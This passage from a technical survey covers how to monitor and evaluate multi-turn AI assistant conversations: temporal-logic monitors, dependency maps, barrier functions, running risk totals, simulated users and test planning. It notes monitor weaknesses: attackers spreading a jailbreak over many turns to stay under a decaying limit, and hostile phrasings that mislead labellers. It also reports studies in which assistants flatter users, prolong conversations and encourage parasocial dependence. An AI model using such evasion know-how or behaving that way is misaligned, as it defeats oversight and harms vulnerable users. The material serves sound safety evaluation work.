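Few product managers can write such formulas. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had a language model translate English requirements into past-time formulas, write the monitors and check its own output. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a system that checks software agents' plans before they run, gives some idea of the errors to expect. When four models wrote formulas directly, the weakest, GPT-4.1 nano, produced 182 valid formulas out of 655, while Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 493 out of 494. *CaMeLoT* avoids invalid formulas by limiting the model to a list of templates, such as "b only after a". A valid formula can still express the wrong requirement, and the model identified exactly the actions that the user's request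 required in only 85 of 97 tasks.

Linear temporal logic describes what happens along one path. It cannot express that the user *could* still do something, which was the concern of the previous section. Branching-time logic can, because it adds the operators "on every path" ($\mathbf{A}$) and "on some path" ($\mathbf{E}$), as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The requirement that Fund A stay available after the user turns it down is

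$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{rejects A} \rightarrow \mathbf{EF}\ \text{buys A}).$$

*CaMeLoT* has a template of this form. It can check the formula because an agent's plan is a short program with known branches. Nobody has such a program for a conversation, so an evaluator would have to model what the user and the assistant might say next, or use sampling to estimate what is reachable.

### What these monitors detect

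SpecGuard labels each turn with up to 15 facts about the user's message, the reply and the history. It then checks for ten forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. One of the six, $\mathbf{F}(H \wedge \mathbf{X}G)$, matches when the user states a harmful aim ($H$) and at the next turn asks the assistant to continue and gets substantive help without an effective refusal ($G$). Every pattern requires substantive help from the assistant, so a hostile message alone never raises an alarm.

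Li, Chen and colleagues tested it on 10,075 conversations from public collections. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share that the four single-turn patterns alone would have detected.

| Collection | Conversations | Detected | False alarms | Detected by single-turn patterns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 97.1% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 88.3% |
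| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 79.7% |

The six patterns that span multiple turns added 381 correct alarms and only 20 false ones. But the single-turn patterns raised most of the correct alarms, partly because they can use facts about the conversation history, such as whether a harmful aim is still active.

Four existing guard models did much worse, and the best one on each collection detected between 49% and 63%. But they classified each turn separately, so the comparison shows the value of history more than the value of logic. SafeDream, which carries a learned safety estimate from turn to turn, reportedly detected 91.8% on SafeDialBench with 6.6% false alarms. SpecGuard detected 97.6% with 6.7% false alarms, averaged over the two languages. The SafeDream figures come from a separate paper with its own test procedure, so the six-point gap is only a rough guide.

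The SafeMTData figure is also hard to interpret because that collection labels a conversation as an attack even if the assistant's final reply is a refusal, whereas SpecGuard flags a conversation only if the assistant helps. Some of SpecGuard's misses may therefore be attacks that failed.

More than half of the test conversations were violations or attacks. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and the English rates still held, the monitor would raise about 110 false alarms for every correct alarm. The false alarm rate among ordinary users could well be different, because the harmless conversations in a safety benchmark aren't a sample of ordinary use.

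Existing test sets may also be too simple to show what temporal logic adds. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined recorded attacks on software agents and found that the records mostly lacked approvals, times and changes of state. Without recorded approvals, a rule such as "no payment without prior approval" flags every payment, so a list of risky keywords would give the same verdicts.

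Instead of using a monitor, one can give a language model the transcript and the requirement in English and ask whether the transcript satisfies it. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated environments. Their monitor, with a language model as the labeller, detected violations more accurately than language models judging alone. Even with small models as labellers, it matched or beat the strongest judges. The judges became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of requirements grew. Distance doesn't affect a finite-state monitor, which is in the same "heard" state whether the alternative came three turns earlier or three hundred.

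The comparison is biased against the judges, though. They read the requirements in English, while the correct answers came from running the formulas on perfect labels. When the English and the formula gave different answers, a judge that followed the English was marked wrong.

### Replies that rest on withdrawn claims

Some requirements concern what a reply depends on, and these are awkward to express as true-or-false facts about each turn. Suppose the user tells the adviser at turn 1 that they won't need the money for ten years. The adviser concludes that shares are suitable and therefore recommends Fund A. At turn 6 the user mentions that they will need the money next year. A reply at turn 7 that continues to set up the purchase is fluent and consistent with the first five turns, but it depends on a statement that is no longer true.

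He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, check for this with a *dependency map*, a record of every claim, what it rests on and whether it still stands. "Linear-time" in the paper's subtitle refers to the speed of the check and has nothing to do with linear temporal logic. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting, undermining or revising a claim.
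2. An ordinary program uses them to update the map, marking each claim as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.
3. The program matches the proposed reply to a claim in the map and follows the links back through everything the claim rests on.
4. The reply passes if every claim it reaches is active or resolved.

In the example, the claim "ten years" is now abandoned. The walk from "buy Fund A" reaches it through "shares are suitable", so the reply fails. A reply about Fund A's fee still passes, because the fee doesn't depend on the user's plans.

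In 64 test scenarios with known dependencies, following the whole chain identified all 198 conclusions that had lost support and no others. Looking only one link back gave the correct set in 13 scenarios. GPT-4o also gave the correct set in all 64 when given only the relevant chain, and in 61 when given the full record of about 51,000 tokens. The program's main advantages over GPT-4o are therefore cost and predictability.

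Building the map is the weak point. On a 13-turn conversation between engineers, four language models scored from 0.59 to 0.91 at identifying the operations, where 1 is perfect. On the four turns where claims changed status, which matter most for this check, they scored from 0.47 to 0.83. The effect on the final answers was correspondingly modest. In long open-ended conversations, models using the map scored 0.249 on questions whose evidence had later changed, compared with 0.202 for ordinary retrieval of earlier messages. Where nothing had changed, the scores were 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with ordinary retrieval. These answer scores measure quality, so they can't be compared with SpecGuard's detection and false-alarm rates.

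A grounded reply can also be false or unsafe. The agreeing chatbot described earlier, which always supports the claim the user has just made, could pass this check at every turn, as long as nobody withdrew the claim.

### Keeping a conversation inside a safe region

A temporal formula is a natural way to write requirements about events. Other requirements concern a quantity that rises and falls, such as how angry two pupils are while an assistant helps them settle a quarrel. Control engineers describe such a system by a state $s_t$, a rule for how it changes, and a *safe set* that it must not leave. In a conversation, the next state depends on the reply $r_t$ and on the user's next message:

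$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, r_t, x_{t+1}).$$

A *barrier function* $b$ gives the distance to the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. A reply passes if, whatever the user might say next,

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\, b(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If $b$ starts at zero or above and every reply passes, then $b$ is still at least $(1-\alpha)^t\, b(s_0)$ after $t$ turns, which is never negative. So the conversation never leaves the safe set. With $\alpha = 1$, the test requires only that the next state be safe. A smaller $\alpha$ also stops the conversation from approaching the edge too quickly.

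As an invented example, let $s$ be the tension in the quarrel on a scale from 0 to 10, with a limit of 8, so that $b(s) = 8 - s$. Asking who started it can raise the tension by up to 3 points, a neutral question can raise it by up to 1, and a calming reply never raises it.

| Tension now | Replies that pass with $\alpha = 1$ | Replies that pass with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all three | all three |
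| 4 | all three | neutral or calming |
| 6 | neutral or calming | neutral or calming |
| 7 | neutral or calming | calming |
| 8 | calming | calming |

Backward induction, described earlier, has to work through the conversation turn by turn from the end, whereas a barrier needs only a one-step test and works for conversations of any length. But finding a barrier is difficult. The function $8 - s$ works here because there is always a reply that can't raise the tension. If calming replies could sometimes raise it by a point, no reply would pass the test when the tension was at 8. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, since the tension could still rise by a point every turn.

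In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) train a neural network to serve as the barrier. They represent the dialogue as a state, learn from example conversations how that state changes, and filter out user messages that would move the conversation towards harm. Their filter outperformed safety training, added safety instructions and lightweight guard models against attacks spread over several turns. It can handle states that nobody could write a formula for, but training on examples doesn't prove that the inequality holds for every message a user might send, which the guarantee requires.

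The lookahead that Ramnauth and colleagues recommend for socially sensitive uses is of this kind, and it must work from an estimate of the state. A developer can add a margin for known errors in the estimate. If the estimate of tension may be 3 points too low, the assistant has to treat a reading of 5 as an 8. With $\alpha = 1$, it must then avoid neutral questions at readings of 5 or above, whereas with exact readings it could ask them up to 7. With a poor estimate, the assistant therefore stays safe but can do little except soothe.

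In other settings the state is easier to observe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built guardrails that replace a risky action with a safe one instead of just blocking it. In simulations, the guardrails kept language-model agents from crashing a car or bankrupting a shop, without making the agents worse at their tasks. A simulator records the car's position and the shop's balance exactly, but it has no equivalent record of a user's anger or trust.

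### Running totals and when they should shrink

A running total is a safe set with a single number as its state. Each reply has a cost $k_t$, and the total must stay within a limit $L$:

$$B_t = \lambda B_{t-1} + k_t, \qquad B_t \le L.$$

The factor $\lambda$ determines how much of the old total carries over. With $\lambda = 1$, nothing expires, while with a smaller value, earlier costs gradually fade. The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether the requirement has any effect. The savings adviser, which recommends 20% of the savings at each turn with a limit of 50%, is again an example.

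| Turn | Actually in Fund A | Total with $\lambda = 1$ | Total with $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40% | 40 | 32 |
| 3 | 60% | 60, over the limit | 39.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 80 | 43.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 46.1 |

With decay, the adviser moves all the money without ever breaking the limit. A constant cost $k$ pushes the total towards $k/(1-\lambda)$, which here is exactly 50, so these recommendations would pass the check forever. Decay turns a limit on an amount into a limit on a rate. That is wrong for money, which stays in the fund until the user sells, so this total should fall only then.

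A limit on a rate is right for effects that wear off. Suppose the adviser may remind a user about a subscription they have declined. Each reminder adds 1 to a running total, the total halves every week, and the limit is 2.5. Weekly reminders bring the total close to 2, so the check allows them indefinitely. Reminders twice a week would bring it to about 3.4, so the check would block some of them. With $\lambda = 1$, the total would never shrink, and the third reminder would break the limit even if it came a year after the second.

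The developer also has to decide what makes the total decay. If it shrinks with each turn, ten turns of small talk will clear it, so calendar time is better for reminders. If it resets with each new conversation, a user can avoid the limit by starting a new one, and an assistant can bring up the subscription once in every chat without reaching the limit.

Some safety systems add up a less definite quantity. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a framework for risk that accumulates over a conversation, and SafeDream's running safety estimate is similar. When a system adds up a model's risk scores, small errors add up too. If a judge scores every harmless reply 0.02 too high, the total is a full point too high after 50 turns, and long conversations raise alarms just because they are long. Decay limits this error, which never exceeds 0.2 with $\lambda = 0.9$. But decay also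 lets a patient attacker stay under the limit by spreading an attack over enough turns. No value of $\lambda$ avoids both problems, so a developer who needs the system to remember many turns needs a more accurate judge.

### Which requirements each method can express

| Requirement | Temporal logic | Safe set | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alternative comes up before the user commits | yes | yes, if the state records whether one has come up | no |
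| The adviser explains the fees by turn 3 | yes | yes, if the state includes the turn number | no |
| Fund A never holds more than half the savings | only with a case for each possible total | yes | yes, without decay |
| Tension never passes 8 | yes, but without warning as it approaches | yes | only if costs can be negative |
| Reminders stay below a certain rate | awkwardly | yes, if the state includes recent reminders | yes, with decay |
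| A rejected option stays available | only in branching-time logic | yes, if the safe states are those from which the user can still get it | no |
| A commission doesn't affect recommendations | no | no | no |

A safe set can cover any prohibition that a finite-state monitor can check, but only because the developer can put anything into the state. For example, a monitor's "waiting", "heard" and "broken" can themselves serve as states, with the first two as the safe set. In practice, the approaches differ in how easy it is to write the requirement and to explain a failure. A report that "the user committed at turn 4 and no alternative had come up" is more useful to the person who has to fix the adviser than a barrier value of −0.3.

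The last row fails everywhere because it compares conversations, and each of these methods checks one at a time.

For most written policies, a developer should start with temporal logic and use a running total wherever the policy contains an amount. Safe sets are worth the extra work when the state can be measured reliably and someone can say how much one reply might change it.

### How far the labels can be trusted

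Alamdari and colleagues prove that, given "a perfect labeling function", no continuation of the conversation could satisfy the formula once their monitor reports a violation. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that their monitors implement their formulas exactly, and state that the proof doesn't cover errors in labelling. They also replayed 1,652 records of why SpecGuard had raised an alarm, and all of them reproduced the match. This confirms that the monitor followed its labels, but not that the labels were right.

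SpecGuard applied the same ten formulas to Chinese and English conversations, but raised false alarms in 2.8% of the harmless Chinese ones and 10.7% of the harmless English ones. Since the formulas were identical, the difference must come from the labels or from the conversations.

A formula can also magnify labelling errors. Suppose the adviser names no alternative for 20 turns and the user then commits, so the conversation should fail. If the labeller wrongly marks 2% of replies as naming an alternative, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. A single error moves the monitor permanently to "heard", so the monitor passes about a third of these bad conversations. False alarms build up in the same way. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of messages as commitments, then 18% of good conversations in which the first alternative comes after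 20 turns will fail before it comes.

The developer can change the formula to suit the labeller. Requiring two turns with an alternative reduces the share of bad conversations that pass from 33% to 6%. However, it also causes a false alarm in every conversation where the adviser named an alternative only once, which the original sentence allowed.

Hostile users make the problem worse, because they write half the text that the labeller reads. They can use an unusual phrasing that a keyword rule misses, or write a message that misleads a language model about what is going on. It is therefore wrong to assume that the labeller's errors are independent, since someone who finds one phrasing that works can use it at every turn. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them, but expect defenders to benefit more.

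Where possible, facts should come from a source other than the text. The adviser's software records when it moves money, so the transaction log can give a more reliable value of $c_t$ than an interpretation of words like "go ahead". No log records whether the user heard of an alternative. A program can reliably check whether a reply names another fund, but the user may have missed the name in a long reply. Asking a language model "Would this user have noticed the alternative?" is closer to the original sentence but will produce more errors. Whichever method the developer chooses, people should label a sample of the same turns by hand, and the evaluator should report the error rate for each fact separately. Because most turns contain no commitment, a labeller could miss half of all commitments and still have an overall accuracy of 98%.

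## Producing the conversations to be tested

Checking a formula or a running total requires conversations, and how an evaluator produces them determines which failures can appear. An evaluator can send a fixed list of user messages, have a simulated user react to the replies, branch from a saved point in a conversation, continue real conversations, or recruit people to talk to the system.

### Fixed scripts

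With a *fixed script*, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the assistant replies. Every assistant receives the same messages, and the tester can change one thing at a time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking, with five signs of distress added. In one version all five come in the last message, and in the other they come one at a time, every fifth turn. GPT-5.5 met the standard set by mental health support workers in 59% of conversations with the signs together and 3% with them spread out. Since the rest of the script is identical, the spacing must explain most of that difference.

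A script can test requirements on what the assistant says, such as whether the savings adviser mentions an alternative by turn 3 or gives in when the user asks a third time about borrowing against the house. A script cannot show steering, because the user's next message never depends on the assistant's reply. If the adviser talks the user out of Fund A at turn 2, the scripted user still asks at turn 3 how to buy it. In Peart and colleagues' study, when a model asked how the user was feeling, the user's next message was still about the task. One of the researchers read 30 complete conversations to check that the messages still made sense, and found only mild inconsistencies.

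In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used much longer scripts to test whether assistants keep to a style set by their standing instructions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, divided equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Three models answered every script in three conditions: with no style instruction, with an instruction to be sarcastic, and with one to be cold and machine-like. A judge model rated the resulting 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathy and human-likeness. Because every condition used the same messages, the researchers could measure how much each styled reply differed from the same model's ordinary reply.

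| Model | Sarcastic: distance from ordinary style, early → late | Cold: distance from ordinary style, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |

All three models drifted back towards their ordinary style, although Gemini stayed almost as sarcastic as it began. The drift was stronger in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment. In a separate single-message test that instructed the models to be psychologically harmful, Gemini complied in all 100 trials and the other two models in none.

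A change of topic can't explain the drift, because the ordinary replies answered the same messages. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the user's messages before any reply existed, so they couldn't respond to the mockery over the 100 turns. A real user might have become annoyed, which might have kept the sarcasm going, or might have left. In long conversations, a sliding window also dropped the oldest messages from the model's view, and the judge received only the latest exchange. The study can therefore track style from turn to turn, but it would miss a contradiction between what the assistant told the user at turn 10 and at turn 80.

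Frozen user messages don't always change the average result much. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how well models reason about a user's situation, compared several ways of producing the user's messages on the same 200 cases. Models passed 36.5% of the cases when the user reacted to their replies and 35.0% when the messages were frozen from an earlier run, a difference of three cases. When fixed templates supplied the user's information instead, the pass rate rose to 43.5%. The templates apparently made the task easier, perhaps because the model no longer had to draw the information out.

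### Simulated users who react

A simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message, so the conversation can show steering, feedback between the two sides, and recovery from mistakes. The tester gives the simulator a goal, some private facts, and rules for when to reveal them. Some testers don't trust the results enough to rank models by them. *PresenceBench* (2026) ran six scenarios this way but used them only for diagnosis, and took its benchmark scores from fixed scripts.

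*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a persistent simulated user to test whether assistants encourage *parasocial* attachment, in which someone treats a chatbot as a person, bonds with it or comes to depend on it. Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters: a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer and a widowed retiree. Each opened with an ordinary message, such as a request for help with homework. In three conditions the simulator gradually escalated one of these behaviours, in a fourth it escalated all three, and in the control condition it escalated none. Each of the eight models tested had five conversations of up to 12 turns for every combination of character and condition, 800 in total.

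The simulator could end a conversation early only if the assistant had refused so often that no realistic way to escalate remained, or had accepted so completely that nothing was left to escalate. Milder resistance, such as suggesting a therapist, was not a reason to stop. Of the 9,600 possible turns, 7,516 took place.

A judge scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). Combined escalation raised the overall score significantly above the control in six of the eight models, but not in the two Claude models. Averaged over all conditions, scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. A second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order but found a significant rise in only four. Without the control condition, it would be unclear whether the higher scores reflected the escalation or only the characters or the length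 of the conversation.

Early stopping complicates comparisons of late turns, because only conversations that neither side ended reach turn 12. Control conversations had no such way to end early and almost always ran to full length. Singh and colleagues filled in the missing turns in two ways, and the same six models still showed a significant rise.

The simulator is instructed to play a character who has no moments of insight and keeps escalating however the assistant responds. This makes the pressure consistent, but no reply can change the user's mind, so *CoMPASS* can measure whether an assistant gives way but not whether it steers the user. Measuring steering requires a simulated user who can be persuaded, and the result then depends on how easily that user is persuaded.

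Two runs of the same scenario rarely produce the same conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants tell users what they want to hear, compared pairs of such runs over ten turns. In pairs where the assistant ended up behaving differently, the conversations first diverged at turn 4.2 on average. But each assistant's overall failure rate varied by only three to five percentage points when the whole test was repeated, so the rate is much more reliable than the outcome of any one scenario.

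### Branches and automated auditors

Branching measures the effect of a single reply. The tester saves a conversation at one point, writes two different replies, and continues the conversation many times from each. All the continuations share the same history up to that point, so nothing earlier can explain a difference between the two groups. Suppose the user asks the adviser where to put 10,000 dollars. One reply recommends only Fund A, and the other also describes Fund B and a savings account. If simulated users buy Fund A in 40 of 50 continuations after the first reply and 25 of 50 after the second, the choice of reply made a difference of 30 percentage points, give or take 18.

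A tree of such branches can also show whether an option the user rejected is still reachable. The number of paths multiplies with every turn, so branching at one or two decisions is more practical, though this misses influence that built up before the branch.

Automated auditing tools can create the scenarios and the conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives an *auditor* model a short written instruction, such as to check whether the assistant will conceal a fee. The auditor invents a setting, plays the user, makes up the results of any software tools the assistant calls, and can rewind to an earlier turn to try a different message. A judge model scores the transcripts. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such instructions.

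Rewinding helps Petri find failures but makes it unsuitable for estimating how common they are. If the auditor tries five different messages and only the last one works, the final transcript shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen to real users, who can't rewind. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, is better suited to measuring frequency. It starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and reports how often the behaviour appears. New scenarios are harder for a developer to train against than a public list, but two results are comparable only if both runs used the same starting settings. The rate also applies only to scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour.

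Assistants may behave better if they recognise that a situation is invented. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model suspected its user was simulated, but a model could have noticed without mentioning it.

### Continuing real conversations

Huang and colleagues used logs of real conversations to extend their *EUDAIMONIA* test beyond opening messages. They began with 55,207 conversations from WildChat, which had also supplied the opening messages. Each conversation had two to five turns and a clean first reply. Automatic filters and a manual review reduced these to 229 in which a later ChatGPT reply broke at least one requirement of their design code, for example by flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation.

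Sixteen models then answered each of the 541 user messages, given the real conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies. A model failed a check if any of its replies in that conversation broke the requirement. Grok-4.7 did best, failing at least one check in 39% of the conversations, compared with 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 95% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. These conversations were chosen because ChatGPT had failed in them, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

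The method uses real users' words and can reveal failures that follow a clean start. It does not show how a model's own earlier replies would affect the conversation, because a model that would have set a firm boundary at turn 1 has to continue from ChatGPT's reply instead. The conversations are also short, averaging 2.4 turns.

Huang and colleagues partly filled this gap with a simulated user. Three models replied to 90 opening messages, and each conversation then continued for three more exchanges. A later reply broke a requirement in 82.4% of cases where the first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where the first reply had met it.

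*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces what influenced a model's replies, uses another compromise. It has the model write four versions of each ordinary reply and keeps the one closest to the recorded reply, so the logged user's next message usually still makes sense. In a safety test, though, this would tend to discard the replies in which the model behaves differently from the original assistant, which are the ones the evaluator wants to see.

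### What people do that simulated users don't

Sessions with people are the only direct way to learn whether a conversation changed what someone believes, notices or chooses, but they are slow and expensive, and they rarely reveal uncommon failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in 200 sessions. It would also be wrong to recruit lonely people and push them towards dependence on a chatbot, so tests of the most serious harms need simulated users.

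Simulated users have to resemble real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. The simulators tended to give all the details at once and to try another approach instead of complaining.

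Real users complain more than simulated ones. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, users pointed out an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models simulating users were predictable, cooperative and well organised.

An overly compliant simulated user makes customer service look easy but can make steering look worse than it is. Suppose simulated users accept 90% of the adviser's recommendations and real users accept 60%. If each decision is independent, 73% of simulated users accept three in a row, compared with 22% of real ones. An overly persistent simulated user can make customer service look harder than it is. If most real customers drop a request after one refusal, a simulator that repeats it ten times is a useful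 stress test, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary customers.

To check simulators against real transcripts, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, worked in three steps:

1. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers.
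2. A program sorted the descriptions from real and simulated conversations into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group, using a measure that is 0 when the two mixtures are identical.

Two samples of real users with similar coding tasks differed by 0.028. The closest of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the gaps were larger for writing tasks. Gemini reproduced users who rejected a solution or asked for another, but not terse, businesslike ones, and it added thanks and greetings that real users rarely wrote.

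Better models don't always simulate users more realistically. In the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter model was closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter one. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation slightly reduced the gap, to 0.226. Instructions may not help. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to imitate the behaviour they had observed in people, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, although some individual habits became more realistic.

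Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators, then having people do a smaller set that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard tasks. If the assistants rank differently with people, the simulated ranking is not reliable. An evaluator interested in steering should also compare how often real and simulated users accept a recommendation, ask for alternatives, change their minds and leave, because a simulator can match people's tone without matching these behaviors.

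### How long the conversations should be

A test of 12 turns provides no direct evidence about turn 13. To extend the result, the evaluator has to assume something about how the risk changes. The table gives the 95% upper limits after 300 test conversations without a failure, under the favourable assumption that the chance of failure per turn never rises and turns fail independently.

| Length of each test | Turns tested | Highest plausible failure rate per turn | Highest plausible chance of failure over 500 turns |
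|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 1,500 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 12 turns | 3,600 | 0.083% | 34% |
| 40 turns | 12,000 | 0.025% | 12% |

Even a perfect result on 300 conversations of 40 turns therefore can't rule out failure for about one in eight heavy users. If standards slip as conversations grow, the limit no longer holds. Short tests can still catch failures that appear early. In *CoMPASS*, the models that clearly encouraged dependence under combined escalation typically first did so between turns 6 and 8, so a 12-turn test can detect this failure but a five-turn test would miss it.

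Studies count length differently. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tests conversations to a depth of 101, but it counts user and assistant messages separately, so this is about 50 turns. The models it tested gave fewer safe replies as conversations continued, but length alone may not be responsible, because the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies changed along with the number of turns. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) separates length from pressure. In one condition the user only says "Continue.", while in another the user makes increasingly demanding requests over the same number of turns.

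Singh and colleagues also ran a 36-turn pilot of *CoMPASS* with combined escalation, which ended with a Grok model calling the user "my beloved". A single run can't show how common this is. The simulator's instructions also have early, middle and late stages, so a run three times as long probably spent about three times as many turns in the most intense stage.

To calibrate a short test, the evaluator needs some long conversations with the same assistant and the same kind of user. Suppose 0.5% of turns fail in the short test. At a constant rate, 18% of 40-turn conversations should contain a failure, or about 9 in 50. If 19 do, the short test is missing failures that happen later in the conversation. Repeating the comparison with several assistants shows whether the short test at least ranks them correctly.

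Testers can also examine late turns without generating every long conversation from scratch. *ContextEcho* (2026) took a real coding session of 1,242 turns, saved it at 12 points, and asked 23 models a set of questions about their identity at each point. A tester can examine the adviser the same way, by asking the question about borrowing against the house after 0, 50 and 400 turns of a real log. The comparison should include an unrelated log of the same length, to separate the effect of what the user said from that of length. As with *EUDAIMONIA*, though, the earlier replies in a log may come from a model other than the one being tested.

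A simulated conversation, however long, cannot reproduce several weeks of someone's life. Between sessions, users may lose sleep, talk to a friend or see a fund they invested in fall by 10%. A simulation can include these events, but only a study that follows people over time can measure how they affect real users.

### Memory between sessions

*CoMPASS* lets its simulated user begin a later message as though weeks had passed, but the assistant still has access to the whole conversation. Many real products save a few notes when a session ends and give the assistant only those notes next time. If the user tells the adviser in March that they need the money next year, the notes might record only "interested in shares". In April the adviser could then make an unsuitable recommendation, even though it answers every message sensibly.

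To test this, the evaluator has to end each session, let the product write its own notes, and open a new conversation that carries over only those notes. The simulated user also needs a record of what they remember and what they did between sessions. Running the same users again with memory switched off shows what difference memory makes. The evaluator should save the notes as well as the transcripts, because the fault may lie in what the product kept.

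Many published tests leave out memory. Peart and colleagues, for instance, sent messages directly to the models, without a consumer product's memory and safety filters, which they note might change the replies.

### A test plan for the savings adviser

The developer wants to know whether the adviser moves too much money into one fund, fails to mention alternatives, favours funds that pay a commission, forgets what users told it, or gives in to repeated requests. No single way of producing conversations is enough to test for all five problems.

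| Part | Conversations | Adviser replies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with people | 60 people, about 10 turns each | 600 | How people respond to advice, and which options they consider before and after |
| Fixed scripts | 20 scripts of 12 turns, each run 5 times with a commission in the instructions and 5 times without | 2,400 | Whether the commission changes the advice |
| Simulated users | 300 conversations of up to 12 turns | up to 3,600 | The limit on one fund, and alternatives before commitment |
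| Branches | 10 saved histories, 2 replies each, 50 continuations of 4 turns | 4,000 | How far one reply steers the final choice |
| Linked sessions | 30 simulated users, 6 sessions of 8 turns, with and without memory | 2,880 | Forgotten facts, and slipping standards |
| Real logs | 200 conversations from a pilot, about 5 turns each | 1,000 | Replies to wording that nobody on the team would have invented |

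The whole plan needs at most 14,480 replies from the adviser. The sessions with people should come first, because they show how often real users accept advice, object or leave. The developer can adjust the simulators to match half of these sessions, then check the simulators against the other half. If simulated users still accept far more recommendations than people do, the developer should fix the simulators before running the branches. Participants should ask about their own savings but move only play money, although they may take more risks with it than with real money.

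The 300 simulated conversations should use two simulators from different companies, and most of the simulated users should behave like ordinary customers. Thirty conversations with a very persistent user, if all are free of failures, would be useful additional evidence, but the developer should report them separately. A conversation ends when the user has finished investing or leaves, or at turn 12. A minimum length would be a mistake here because a customer who leaves at turn 3 is part of the result. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a study of emotional support, does set a minimum, at turn 8. If none of the 300 conversations breaks the limit on one fund, the failure rate for users like the simulated ones is probably below 1%.

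The five repeats of each fixed script resemble one another, so the developer should compare the two versions script by script instead of treating all 200 conversations as independent. If the adviser recommends the commission-paying fund more often in 16 of the 20 scripts and less often in the other 4, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

In the linked sessions, the user says in session 1 that they need the money next year, and asks about borrowing against the house in sessions 1, 3 and 6. If the adviser refuses in session 1 but agrees in session 6 only when memory is on, the developer can check the saved notes for the cause. If it also agrees in session 6 with memory off, the notes can't be the cause, and the developer should look at what the user said in that session.

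## Scoring a conversation and reporting the result

Evaluators must give each transcript a verdict and then combine the verdicts into a rate. Their choices at either step can change which assistant looks safer.

### How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose the savings adviser must mention an alternative before the user commits money, and a judge scores each of its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 in three ten-turn conversations.

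| Conversation | Mean | Lowest score | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: nine replies at 10, one at 1 | 9.1 | 1 | mentioned |
| Y: all replies at 6 | 6 | 6 | mentioned |
| Z: all replies at 8 | 8 | 8 | never mentioned |

Each conversation ranks first under some defensible rule. X ranks first by mean score, and Z ranks first by lowest score. If the developer treats the requirement as binding, Z fails regardless of how its replies scored, and Y then ranks first by lowest score.

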